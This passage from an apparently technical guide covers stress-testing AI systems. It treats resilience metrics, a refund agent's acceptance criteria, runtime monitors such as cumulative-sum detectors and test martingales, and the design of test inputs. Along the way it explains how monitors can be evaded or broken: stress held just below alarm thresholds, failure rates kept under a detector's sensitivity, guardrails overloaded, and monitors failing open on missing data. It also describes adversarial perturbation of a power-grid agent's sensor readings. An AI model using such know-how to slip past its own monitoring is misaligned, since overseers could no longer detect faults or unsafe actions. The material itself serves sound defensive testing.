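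- The random program imitates faulty sensors. At each five-minute step, with probability $p$, it picks one measurement and either sets it to zero or multiplies it by a random factor. The error lasts 30 minutes on average.
- The gradient program imitates a subtle attacker. It nudges each measurement up and down to estimate how the agent's preference for its best action would change, then shifts the measurements to make that action less attractive. It changes no value by more than 10%, a limit chosen so that the grid's own error checks would not notice.
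- The learned program uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to find the most damaging moments and methods. It can wait, replace values with zero or a very large number, or make changes of up to 10% that steer the agent towards a particular action.

Let $R^u_k$ and $R^p_k$ be the agent's reward at step $k$ in the unperturbed and perturbed runs, and $a^u_k$ and $a^p_k$ its actions. The notation $1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The main measures are:

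| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Reward lost | $\sum_k R^u_k - \sum_k R^p_k$ |
| Changed actions | $\sum_k 1[a^p_k \ne a^u_k]$ |
| Steps before grid failure | $\sum_k 1[\text{grid in a legal state at step } k]$ |
| Area between the reward curves | $\int (R^u - R^p)\,dt$ from the start of the perturbation |
| Degradation time | $t_{\min} - t_{\text{start}}$, where $t_{\min}$ is the time of the lowest reward |
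| Restoration time | $t_{\max} - t_{\min}$, where $t_{\max}$ is the time of the highest reward after that |

Tjhay and colleagues also divided total reward by the number of actions, to detect an agent that keeps the grid running only by intervening more often. They averaged the results over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks of grid operation.

Under the random and gradient programs, the agent kept more than 90% of its usual reward and survival time, except under the random program at $p = 100\%$. However, random errors greatly reduced the reward per action, so a resource ceiling would have revealed a problem that a service floor missed. The learned program cut total reward, survival time and reward per action to less than 30% of their usual levels.

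| Program | Changed actions per 1,000 steps | Area per 1,000 steps | Degradation time (steps) | Restoration time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, $p = 20\%$ | 6.1 | 47 | 479 | 527 |
| Random, $p = 40\%$ | 14.8 | 146 | 436 | 481 |
| Random, $p = 60\%$ | 19.3 | 55 | 453 | 411 |
| Random, $p = 80\%$ | 26.6 | 111 | 480 | 393 |
| Random, $p = 100\%$ | 33.7 | 78 | 431 | 405 |
| Gradient | 1.7 | 10 | 476 | 467 |
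| Learned | 53.4 | 109 | 424 | 518 |

By area alone, random errors at $p = 40\%$ were worse than the learned attacker, even though the attacker blacked out the grid far sooner. This is probably because the comparison ends when the grid fails, so reward lost afterwards doesn't count. The area also rises and falls erratically as random errors become more frequent. Chance may explain part of this. The perturbed agent also sometimes earns more than the unperturbed one, and these gains can offset its losses.

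The degradation times are even less useful as a criterion. They all fall between 424 and 480 steps, although the damage varied enormously. Every curve has a lowest point, so even a trivial dip gets a degradation time. Under the gradient program, which did almost no harm, the agent took 476 steps to reach its lowest reward, longer than under the learned attack. A tester who uses this measure should start timing only when service falls below a stated level and stop when it rises above another.

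Tjhay and colleagues set no pass marks, leaving that to future work with grid operators. Their results suggest at least that the acceptance criterion should have a separate clause for survival, and that the bound should apply separately to each kind of perturbation. An average over all seven rows would make the learned attack look much milder than it was.

### What summary metrics lose

Other researchers have tried to summarize the whole curve in one number, which makes designs easier to rank. Beal (2012), in *A Dimensionless Graceful Degradation Metric for Quantifying Resilience*, proposed a ratio that doesn't depend on units or on how many parameters a system has. As the blog post *How resilient is it anyway?* (2012) explains, each combination of operating conditions falls into an acceptable, degraded or failing region. These regions divide any straight line through the space of conditions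 into intervals. The metric is the lowest ratio, across all such lines, of the length of a degraded interval to the length of the acceptable interval next to it. A high ratio means that performance degrades noticeably long before the system fails.

Suppose agent A works acceptably until 20% of its tool calls fail, agent B works acceptably until 10% fail, and both collapse at 30%. Dividing the range between degradation and collapse by the acceptable range gives $10/20 = 0.5$ for A and $20/10 = 2$ for B. B gives more warning relative to its normal range, but A still works acceptably at failure rates between 10% and 20%, where B is already degraded. Most customers would prefer A, so the ratio can't replace a service floor.

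The result also depends on how the tester measures stress. Converting metres to feet doesn't change the ratio, but a nonlinear change of scale does. Suppose another agent performs acceptably with up to 10% of calls failing and collapses at 20%, a ratio of 1. If the tester instead measures the chance of at least one failure in a five-call task, the boundaries become 41% and 67%, and the ratio falls to 0.64. Beal accepts this, and suggests measuring whatever the designer intends to regulate. The exact minimum is usually impossible to compute because there are too many combinations of conditions, so in practice testers would estimate it from a sample of perturbations, which can miss the worst line.

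Yeligeti, Gils and Nowak (2025), in *A composite metric for evaluating system resilience with non-idealistic performance curves*, score a curve of performance over time. The metric suits any system with a measurable level of service, and especially those, such as energy networks, whose performance can rise and fall several times before it recovers. Performance runs from 0 to 1, and the score is a product of four factors:

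$$R = e^{-A/T} \cdot \frac{m^{\kappa} + 1}{2} \cdot e^{-T_\kappa / (T(1 + \kappa))} \cdot r.$$

Here $T$ is the length of the evaluation, $A$ is the area between the curve and perfect performance, $m$ is the lowest performance, $\kappa$ is a critical level the user chooses, and $T_\kappa$ is the time spent below $\kappa$. The last factor, $r$, is 1 if performance ends at exactly 1 and 0 otherwise.

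This improves on area alone. With a one-hour evaluation and $\kappa = 0.5$, a drop to 0.7 for 30 minutes gives

$$R = 0.861 \times 0.918 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.79.$$

A complete nine-minute outage has the same area but scores only 0.39. However, a drop to 0.6 for about 17 minutes also scores 0.79. If the service floor is 0.65, the system that drops to 0.6 should fail and the other system with that score should pass.

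The recovery factor discards even more information. An agent that settles at 99% of its former performance scores zero, the same as one that never recovers at all. The score also depends on the length of the evaluation. Extending it from one hour to two raises the score for the 30-minute drop to 0.7 from 0.79 to 0.85, although the system's behavior is the same.

To check the metric, Yeligeti and colleagues asked 41 people, mostly energy researchers, to compare eight invented curves in pairs. Their ranking matched the metric's. When the answers were resampled to simulate repeated surveys, the two rankings matched exactly 55% to 58% of the time, and most of the other rankings only swapped two curves in the middle. Three existing metrics each ranked the curves differently, and one did not put the survey's worst curve last. Yeligeti and colleagues recommend their score for comparing systems and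 choosing cases for closer study, which is less demanding than deciding whether to accept a system. A score based on a performance curve can detect duplicate refunds only if the performance measure counts them.

### Weakening a requirement on purpose

The bounds in a criterion need not stay constant during a disturbance. Chu, Koe and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, treat degradation as a temporary, planned weakening of a requirement, and recovery as its restoration. They write requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and must not lose sight of it for long:

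$$\Box\,(\text{contact lost} \Rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,5]}\ \text{contact regained}).$$

The box means "always", and the diamond means "at some point in the next 5 seconds". The vehicle may not manage this safely in murky water, so the designer allows the limit to rise from 5 seconds (the optimal requirement) to as much as 15 (the minimal one). At run time, the software weakens the requirement as little as it can while still finding actions that meet it, and tightens it again when conditions improve.

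The logic also measures the margin by which a system meets or misses a requirement. Suppose the vehicle must produce more than 100 newtons of thrust throughout one second, and two readings show 110 and 80. The worst reading is 20 below the requirement, so the margin is −20. Lowering the requirement to 70 newtons raises the margin to +10. The difference between the two margins, 30, is the degree of weakening, which the software is designed to minimize.

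In 100 simulated missions with random failures, vehicles using this method inspected an average of 86 m of pipeline, compared with 50 m for an existing method that used fixed responses. Its results also varied more between missions (a standard deviation of 37 m, compared with 23 m), so a customer who needs a guaranteed minimum should not rely on the higher average. The search added 0.35 seconds to each control cycle, out of the 0.5 seconds available.

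Chu and colleagues say the method is a poor fit for hard safety constraints such as collision avoidance. An acceptance criterion can therefore give the service floor and some time limits both a normal and a weakened value, but conditions on state should have only one value. The criterion should also state the level of stress at which weakening may begin. Otherwise the system could run on the weaker requirement all the time. Weakening on ordinary input should count as a false halt.

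### A specification for a refund agent

The following specification for the shop's support agent is illustrative. It assumes that on ordinary days the agent handles 96% of requests correctly.

| Clause | Criterion | Stress range |
|---|---|---|
| Service floor | Task completion is at least 70% of the ordinary rate | Up to 30% of tool calls fail |
| Resource ceiling | Mean token use per request is at most twice the ordinary mean | Every level, up to all calls failing |
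| Conditions on state | No duplicate or unauthorised refund | Every level, and hostile messages |
| Time to respond | The agent stops within 60 seconds without verified progress | Every level, and hostile messages |
| Time to recover | Completion returns to within 2 points of the ordinary rate in 10 minutes | After every level |
| False halts | At most 0.5% of requests | Ordinary input |

The service floor works out at 67.2% of requests. To rule out a sudden collapse, the tester raises the failure rate in steps of 5 percentage points and allows completion to fall by at most 10 points per step. Continuing to 40%, beyond the range the floor covers, is worthwhile because a collapse at 31% would leave the shop with almost no margin. During an attack, the floor should count only requests from genuine customers.

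Because the token limit applies to the mean, it can miss a single very large request. If 99 requests use the ordinary amount and one uses 100 times as much, the mean is only 1.99 times the ordinary amount. The specification therefore also needs a cap on tokens per request, enforced by the software that carries out the agent's calls.

Duplicate refunds are most likely when the payment system is slow. The agent sends a refund and the payment goes through, but the confirmation gets lost, so the call times out and the agent tries again. A test that only makes calls fail outright would never produce this, so some of the injected faults must block the reply after the payment has succeeded. The criterion must define an unauthorised refund just as exactly, for example as a refund that exceeds the price paid or lacks an approval the shop's policy requires.

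"Verified progress" means a change that software outside the agent can confirm, such as a successful order lookup or a new entry in the payment records. The agent's own statement that it is nearly done doesn't count, and neither does another attempt at the same failed call. The 60-second limit can stop an agent that is only waiting for a tool. In the fault mix used by Iannillo and colleagues, a delayed tool reply took 30 seconds, so two delays in a row would reach the limit. If the shop's tools are often that slow, the 60-second limit will conflict with the limit on false halts, and the designer will have to relax one of them or speed up the tools.

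### How a safe handover counts

When the agent can't finish a request, it should pass it to a clerk. If the tester counted these handoffs as completions, an agent that handed over everything would score 100%. If the tester counted them as wrong answers, the designer would have a reason to make the agent guess instead.

Suppose that at 30% failed calls, an agent completes 690 of 1,000 requests, hands over 275 and gets 35 wrong. Its 69% completion rate meets the service floor. A second version guesses instead of handing over, and 55 of its 275 guesses are right. It completes 74.5% of requests but gets 255 wrong. Judged by the service floor alone, the second version would look better.

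The tester should therefore sort the results into completions, safe handovers and wrong outcomes. Only completions count towards the service floor. Under stress, a safe handover meets the time-to-respond clause and breaks no others. Wrong outcomes need their own limit, for example 5% of requests. Under that limit, the first version would pass and the second would fail. On ordinary input, an unnecessary handover is a false halt. But if the shop's policy requires a person to handle a request, such as a refund above a certain amount, the handover is correct and counts as a completion. The tester should label these requests in the test cases in advance.

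A handover is safe only if the agent has stopped acting on the request, the clerk can see what the agent has already done, and the clerk is warned about any payment whose status is unknown. A clerk also has to be available to take over. If the shop receives 400 requests an hour, the first version would hand over 110 of them, which would keep 11 clerks busy at six minutes per request. The tester should count a handed-over request as a failure if nobody picks it up within a stated time, whatever the agent did.

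## Choosing and calibrating the runtime monitor

Several clauses in the refund agent's specification depend on its runtime monitor. The agent can stop within 60 seconds only if the monitor detects that the agent has made no progress, and many false halts will come from monitor errors. The designer has to choose what the monitor tracks and then set the threshold at which it acts.

Ideally, a monitor would check whether each answer is correct, but the correct answer usually arrives late or never. Monitors therefore rely on surrogates, the term *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues) uses for measurable quantities that tend to change when the system goes wrong.

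### What a monitor can watch

A monitor can check the input before the model processes it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three monitors for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach path the software was designed for. Another flagged any image whose brightness, saturation, visual complexity or number of edges was extreme compared with the training images.

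The first monitor can't detect fog, because fog doesn't change the aircraft's position. The second may detect fog but would probably miss a runway with unfamiliar markings in an otherwise ordinary picture. Both would struggle to detect an attack that changes an image too slightly for a person to notice. Some monitors are built to detect such attacks, but Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues note that other researchers have disputed the accuracy reported for many of them.

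Unfamiliar input is sometimes harmless because a model may handle it well. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a monitor to predict how much a given image would harm performance. They proposed adding haze and blur to road-sign images at various strengths and using the sign classifier's accuracy at each strength as training labels. In their example, the car drives normally if the expected accuracy is above 70%, limits its speed between 40% and 70%, and hands over or stops below 40%. These graded responses suit graceful degradation better than a single alarm, but the monitor learns only from the kinds of damage its designers thought to simulate.

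The third runway monitor checked internal activations. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the last layer before the output whenever the network found a runway correctly, and enclosed those values in a set of boxes. In service, values outside every box trigger a rejection. This can catch errors on images that look ordinary, but it misses any error whose activations fall inside a box. The boxes also apply only to the weights they were built from, so a classifier that adapts while running would soon need new ones.

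Another approach compares outputs with each other. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a tool called Clemont that flags similar inputs with dissimilar outputs. It raises an alarm when a new input $x$ and a past input $x'$ satisfy

$$d(x, x') \le \varepsilon \quad \text{but} \quad d(y, y') > \delta,$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are the outputs, $d$ measures distance, and the designer chooses $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Clemont stores past decisions and shows a person every earlier case that conflicts with the new one. It needs no access to the model's internals, and it worked on models with more than 350 million parameters. Even models trained to be robust produced many conflicts.

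In a shop, such a monitor could detect when the refund agent treats two nearly identical requests differently. It would miss mistakes the agent makes every time, such as refusing all late returns when the policy allows some. It would also raise false alarms near legitimate cutoffs. If the return period is 30 days, requests on days 30 and 31 are similar but should have different outcomes.

For agents, the most useful signals are often in their behaviour. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, point out that an acceptable final answer can conceal loops, unnecessary tool calls and unsafe actions. Three simple monitors cover different parts of this problem:

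- A counter of repeated calls reacts quickly, but it misses a loop in which the agent changes each call slightly. The accounting agent tried one correction after another, so its calls may not have been identical.
- A spending limit catches that loop whatever the calls look like, but only after the agent has spent the money.
- A check for verified progress can react earlier than a spending limit, but slow tools can set it off.

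None of these would have caught the code assistant in Mandiant's security test, so a designer needs several monitors that fail in different ways. But their false alarms add up. If four monitors each wrongly flag 1% of ordinary inputs, together they may flag up to 4%.

Few organisations appear to monitor the whole system. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and divided a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent's workflow, the computing infrastructure and the business application. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. Monitoring only some layers makes it harder to find the cause of an alarm, because a bad answer may come from corrupted data two layers away.

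### Missed events, false halts and detection delay

Calibration balances false halts against missed events and detection delay. A missed event is real trouble that triggers no response, and detection delay is the time from the start of the trouble to the alarm. A more sensitive threshold reduces both but causes more false halts.

When trouble is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests, well within the refund agent's limit of 0.5% on false halts. A service with 100,000 requests a day will then have about 100 false halts a day. If 20 requests a day involve real trouble and the monitor catches 18 of them, only 18 of its roughly 118 daily alarms, or about 15%, are real.

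The disruption from false alarms depends on what each alarm does. If each one sends a request to a clerk who spends six minutes on it, 100 false alarms a day take up ten hours of work. If each one stops the whole service, the service stops every 14 minutes on average. Staff who see mostly false alarms may also start to ignore alarms altogether, which is known as alert fatigue.

Requiring two alarms in a row would cut a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to one in a million only if false alarms were independent, and they rarely are. An unusual but harmless batch of orders can trigger the monitor repeatedly, so the designer should measure the rate of double alarms on real logs. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking a threshold on data from a later period than the data used to set it, because ordinary behaviour changes with the seasons and with each new version of the model.

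Missed events are harder to measure because they trigger no alarm. In the same example, the monitor misses 2 requests out of nearly 100,000. A reviewer who checked 1,000 unflagged requests at random would have about a 2% chance of finding at least one. The tester therefore has to inject known faults and count how many the monitor catches. Random checks are still useful for finding common failures that nobody thought to inject.

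The longer a monitor takes to detect a problem, the less time remains to switch safely to the fallback. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical systems, warns that monitoring gives limited protection if it detects a problem too late or if operators lack the time, information or authority to act. The tester should therefore measure the time from the first bad input to the moment the fallback is in control.

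### A cumulative-sum detector

A single failed tool call is normal, so a monitor needs to recognise when failures have become more frequent. A cumulative-sum detector does this by adding up evidence from each call. Suppose 2% of tool calls normally fail, and the designer wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 20%. A failure is ten times as likely at the higher rate, and a success is slightly less likely. The logarithms of these ratios give the scores:

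$$\text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.20}{0.02} = 2.30, \qquad \text{success: } \ln\frac{0.80}{0.98} = -0.20.$$

After each call, the detector adds the score $w_t$ to its running sum $S_t$, but never lets the sum fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t).$$

The alarm sounds when the sum reaches 5. For example:

| Call | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Success | Failure | Success | Success | Failure | Success | Failure |
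| Sum | 0 | 2.30 | 2.10 | 1.90 | 4.20 | 4.00 | 6.30 (alarm) |

From a starting value of zero, two failures cannot trigger the alarm, because they add only 4.61. Three failures trigger it if no more than nine successes come between the first and the third.

When 2% of calls fail, the sum tends to fall by 0.15 per call and spends most of its time at zero. When 20% fail, it tends to rise by 0.30 per call. If calls fail independently, the alarm sounds on average about 17 calls after the failure rate rises to 20%. At the normal 2% rate, a false alarm occurs about once in 2,600 calls.

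A threshold of 5 may be acceptable for a small service, but a service with 100,000 calls a day would have nearly 40 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 10 reduces this to about one every four days and only doubles the average detection delay, to about 34 calls. The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it. This makes a cumulative sum much more efficient than reacting to single failures.

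The detector works best for the change it was designed to find. Its sum tends to rise only when the failure rate is above about 8%. If the rate rises only to 5%, the sum still tends to fall, and the alarm may take a long time to sound. An attacker who keeps the failure rate just below 8% could do harm for a long time, so the designer may want a second detector whose scores are set for a smaller rise.

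Real failures also come in bursts. A network fault that makes three calls in a row fail will trigger the alarm, even if the network recovers a second later. The designer could count such a burst as one failure, but the monitor would then take longer to detect a lasting fault.

### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

A cumulative-sum detector will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. A test martingale offers a stronger guarantee, because it limits the chance that a false alarm will ever occur. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the failure rate is above the acceptable level. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, write the gambler's money after $t$ outcomes as

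$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - \epsilon)\bigr).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the acceptable failure rate, and $z_i$ is the loss on outcome $i$, for example 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The bet size $\lambda_i$ may depend only on earlier outcomes and must keep the money at or above zero.

With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and a constant bet of 9.18, each failure multiplies the money by 10 and each success multiplies it by 0.816. If exactly 2% of calls fail, the average multiplier is

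$$0.02 \times 10 + 0.98 \times 0.816 = 1.$$

The game is then fair, and at any lower failure rate the gambler loses on average. Someone who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at $1,000 and leave with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. An alarm set at 1,000 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever going off falsely. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proves the same kind of bound for a monitor that checks whether a model's stated probabilities are still accurate.

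The logarithms of 10 and 0.816 are 2.30 and −0.20, the same scores as in the cumulative sum, but only the cumulative sum restarts whenever it reaches zero. Each restart is another chance for a false alarm, so there is no bound on the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime.

Without restarts, however, a long period of good service can make the monitor slow to detect a later rise in failures. If the failure rate is 20% from the beginning, the gambler reaches $1,000 after about 26 calls. If the rate is 2% for the first 1,000 calls and then rises to 20%, the gambler has almost nothing left when the rise begins and needs more than 500 further calls to reach $1,000.

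*When Your Model Stops Working* deals with this by dividing the initial dollar among many gamblers, one starting at each step. The total stake is still $1, so the bound still holds. If the gambler who starts at call 1,000 receives one millionth of a dollar, they need to multiply it by a billion, which takes about 70 calls at a 20% failure rate.

The choice between the two kinds of guarantee affects how often a monitor raises false alarms and may affect whether it misses real problems. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tested monitors for deployed loan-risk models, including one that restarts. With a threshold of 20, that monitor's average time to a false alarm was guaranteed to be at least 20 months. It raised an alarm in about half of the simulated 12-year runs in which the model's performance stayed at the edge of the acceptable range. The researchers then set thresholds meant to limit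 this to 5% of runs, and the measured rates were between 3.8% and 5.4%. But on the real data for one model, the monitor's value had crossed the old threshold in August 2011 and never reached the new one, so the stricter guarantee removed an alarm that might have been real.

Timans and colleagues use test martingales to monitor many possible settings of a deployed model at once, such as different cutoffs for flagging an unusual input. They stop trusting a setting when its martingale reaches the limit. The false-alarm bound applies to each setting separately, so the chance of a false alarm in at least one setting can exceed it. Similarly, ten monitors with a 0.1% bound each could have up to a 1% chance of at least one false alarm.

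For agents, *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) describes an alarm that can run after each document retrieval or tool call. When it sounds, the system can stop the agent, send the task to a person or make the agent retrieve its information again. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) studies how to detect real changes as quickly as possible while keeping a bound on false alarms over the monitor's lifetime.

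The monitor's limit on false alarms about accuracy holds only if it observes the true outcomes. A failed tool call is visible at once, and a payment record may confirm a refund within minutes, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Most of the images that a robotaxi classifies may never get labels. A monitor that tracks a surrogate for the outcome limits only false alarms about the surrogate, which may change while accuracy stays the same.

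The bound also doesn't guarantee detection. If the failure rate rises only from 2% to 3%, even the best constant bet takes about 3,100 calls to reach $1,000. An alarm on a busy but tolerable day when the rate reaches 3% doesn't count as false, because the rate was above 2%. The designer should therefore set $\epsilon$ at the highest acceptable failure rate, which may be higher than the usual rate.

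### Judging the monitor by its effect on the whole system

A monitor can detect errors accurately and still make a poor safety system. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures of its effect on the whole system. If $H$ is the expected harm and $V$ is the useful service delivered, they amount to:

$$
\begin{aligned}
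\text{harm prevented} &= H(\text{no monitor}) - H(\text{monitor}),\\
\text{harm remaining} &= H(\text{monitor}) - H(\text{perfect model}),\\
\text{service lost} &= V(\text{no monitor}) - V(\text{monitor}).
\end{aligned}
$$

They call these safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. The first two add up to the harm that the model's errors would cause without a monitor.

They tested this on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. The monitor stopped the car when the image had too little contrast or when an object suddenly appeared in front of it. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, usually while the camera image was disturbed by smoke, glare or some other fault. The researchers first scored the monitor on detecting errors in individual images, then on preventing accidents:

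| What counts as success | Harm prevented | Harm remaining | Service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an error in an image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Preventing an accident | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors and wrongly flagged only 6.5% of images. But about 15% of the runs ended in an accident without the monitor, and it prevented only half of those accidents. It also reduced the car's availability, measured by how long the car kept moving, by 80%.

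The base-rate problem probably explains much of that loss. Each run had 220 images, and a 6.5% false-alarm rate means about one false alarm in every 15 images. In the simulation, a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A car that could resume after a false alarm would have lost less service, so the 80% figure depends on the fallback as well as the monitor.

False alarms can also be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone making an emergency landing in a city. The monitor rechecks the landing zones proposed by the drone's model, and if it rejects all of them, the drone opens a parachute where it is. When the researchers scored each proposed zone separately, the monitor removed about 80% of the hazard. When they scored the landing the drone would actually have made, it removed only about a third, because it sometimes rejected a safe zone when there was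 no better one.

Later researchers have adopted these measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them to judge a monitor for a car's perception system. In the runway study, Dario and colleagues apply them to each image separately, counting wrong detections that a monitor rejects, wrong ones it accepts and correct ones it rejects. Like the first pedestrian score, these counts don't show how the rejections would affect the landing as a whole.

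In an acceptance test, the tester can apply these measures by running the same scenarios with and without the monitor, as the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes. For the refund agent, the tester could measure harm as the value of duplicate and unauthorised refunds, and service as the number of requests completed correctly. The results apply only to the model, fallback and conditions tested, so the tester should repeat the comparison after any major change.

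Published evaluations of monitoring tools in live use are scarce. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine report an evaluation in live use. Many of the 45 are vendors' websites, which rarely publish test results, so the figures don't show that the products fail. But customers should expect to test any monitoring tool they buy.

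### When the monitor itself fails

A monitor is also software, and it can fail during the incident it should detect, often because data is missing. Suppose the rule is to halt the system when more than 10% of recent tool calls have failed. If the log stops recording calls, the monitor divides zero failures by zero calls and gets an undefined value. In standard computer arithmetic, checking whether that value exceeds 10% gives "false", so the monitor unintentionally fails open and lets the system keep running.

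The designer can make old or missing data trigger the monitor. For example, the system could treat 30 seconds without a new log entry as a fault, unless it can confirm that no work is waiting. It could also send a harmless test case with a known fault through the monitor every few minutes, and treat the monitor as broken if no alarm follows.

A monitor can also become overloaded, because it often has the most work when the system is under stress. A service with 100,000 requests a day receives one every 0.86 seconds on average. Clemont takes from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision, depending on the model and the method. At two seconds per check, one machine could handle only 43,200 requests a day, and the rest would pile up in a queue. A search that compares each request with every earlier one also slows as the history grows, so a monitor that passes a one-hour test could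 fall behind after a month. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Shield to Target* that attackers can also deliberately overload guardrails, the monitors that check an agent's actions before it carries them out.

When a check doesn't finish in time, the system needs a default. Zhou and colleagues note that failing open lets unsafe actions through, while failing closed denies service to legitimate users. The designer can choose a different default for each type of action. If the refund agent's monitor is unavailable, the agent could still answer questions about delivery dates but hold all refunds for a clerk. A moving car can't just block its next steering command, so it should switch to its baseline controller.

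The tester should check these defaults by making the monitor fail. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that monitors are generally easier to test than the models they watch, because each check gives a yes-or-no result. The tester can cut off the monitor's data, freeze its last reading, delay its answers beyond the time limit and stop it. In each case, the system should switch to the specified default within the time to respond, and an operator should receive an alert that the monitor has failed. The tester should then restore the monitor and check that it resumes with current data, since a backlog of old readings could trigger a false halt or hide a new fault.

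## Building the test inputs

After writing the criterion and calibrating the monitor, the tester needs inputs that stress both. A thorough acceptance test uses four kinds of input stream, namely recorded ordinary load, random faults, faults weighted by real incidents, and a search for the worst case. All four are needed because passing one is weak evidence that the system will pass the others.

### What each kind of stream can show

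Recorded ordinary load comes from the live system's logs. It is the baseline for every comparison and is also used to measure false halts. The recording should cover busy days as well as quiet ones, including the busiest. With an agent, the tester can't just play the log back, because the agent may call a different tool this time and the log has no reply to that call. The tester needs a copy of the database and simulated tools that can respond to any call the agent makes.

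A tester can inject random faults without predicting what might go wrong, either by giving every tool call the same chance of failing or by damaging part of the system at random. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) flipped two bits in one randomly chosen model weight and left them flipped for the whole run. It included 6,814 runs, some of them undamaged for comparison.

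Random faults rarely produce the combination that does the most damage. For example, if 5% of payment calls fail and one failure in 50 is a confirmation lost after the money has moved, such a loss occurs once in 1,000 payment calls.

A test stream can include faults in the proportions that past incident reports suggest. If those reports are representative, results on this stream come closest to predicting how the system will perform in deployment.

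In a worst-case search, a person or a program looks for the input that does the most harm. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting, sometimes as attackers, with agents that had email accounts, file systems and persistent memory. The trained attacker in the power-grid study searched automatically. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a search that finds nothing shows only that it found none within its budget. The tester should therefore state the budget: the number of attempts, the time spent, the attacker's access and the largest change allowed to the input.

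### The timing of the stress

Two streams with the same number of faults can have very different effects, depending on when the faults arrive. These are the main shapes, with examples for the refund agent:

| Shape | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Tool failures jump from 2% to 30% and stay there | Slow detection or a slow response |
| Ramp | The failure rate rises by one percentage point a minute | The level at which service collapses |
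| Short pulses | The payment system drops out for a second at a time | Badly timed retries, or rapid switching to and from the fallback |
| Just below the threshold | Every tool reply takes 55 seconds, when the monitor acts at 60 | Harm that never triggers the monitor |
| Slow drift | Requests get slightly longer and vaguer each week | A threshold that moves along with the signal it should detect |

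A series of short outages can defeat a retry rule that handles a single longer outage well. Suppose the agent waits 5 seconds before its second attempt and 15 more before its third. One-second outages starting at 0, 5 and 20 seconds will make all three attempts fail, although the tool works for 18 of the 21 seconds. This is unlikely to happen by chance, but a scheduled job that briefly locks the payment database could cause it.

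The tester also has to choose how long each fault persists. Iannillo and colleagues classify a fault as permanent if it recurs on every call until somebody fixes it, transient if it soon clears by itself, and intermittent if it comes and goes in bursts.

For example, suppose a task needs one call to each of five tools, and the agent retries each failed call once. A call to a random tool at a random moment has a 20% chance of failing in all three of these cases:

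- Every attempt fails independently with a probability of 20%. The agent completes 82% of tasks.
- One of the five tools is permanently down. The agent completes none.
- All five tools go down together for 12 minutes in every hour. The agent completes about 80% of tasks, if they are short, and fails the rest in a block.

If a service floor specifies only that 20% of tool calls fail, the same agent could pass or fail completely, depending on how persistent the faults are. The criterion should therefore specify both the frequency and the persistence of the faults.

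### How long the stress has to last

The stress has to outlast the slowest reset, memory or queue in the system. For each item in the state inventory, let $\tau_i$ be the time it takes to fill up, fade or reset under the planned stress. The stress should then last for a time

$$T > \max_i \tau_i.$$

Suppose the refund agent receives 12 requests per second but handles only 10, so its 100-request queue fills in 50 seconds. Its context fills in about half an hour, its monitor compares each hour with the previous day, and a scheduled job condenses its long-term memory every Sunday. The test then needs to run for more than a week. Two weeks would be better, because the second condensed memory would build on any errors in the first.

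Milder stress can require a longer test. If only 10.1 requests arrive each second, the same queue takes about 17 minutes to fill, so a ten-minute test would miss the overload.

Some conditions take too long to develop during a test, such as a log that fills its disk in eight months. The tester can start with the disk nearly full or give the test system a smaller one. Speeding up the clock is riskier because the model and its tools still take as long to answer, so timeouts that are harmless in service will start to expire. The test report should state which shortcut the tester used. Without a shortcut, a test that ends early can miss a later failure, such as an adapting classifier that looks stable for 256 batches and then collapses.

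### A fault mix from 57,240 problem reports

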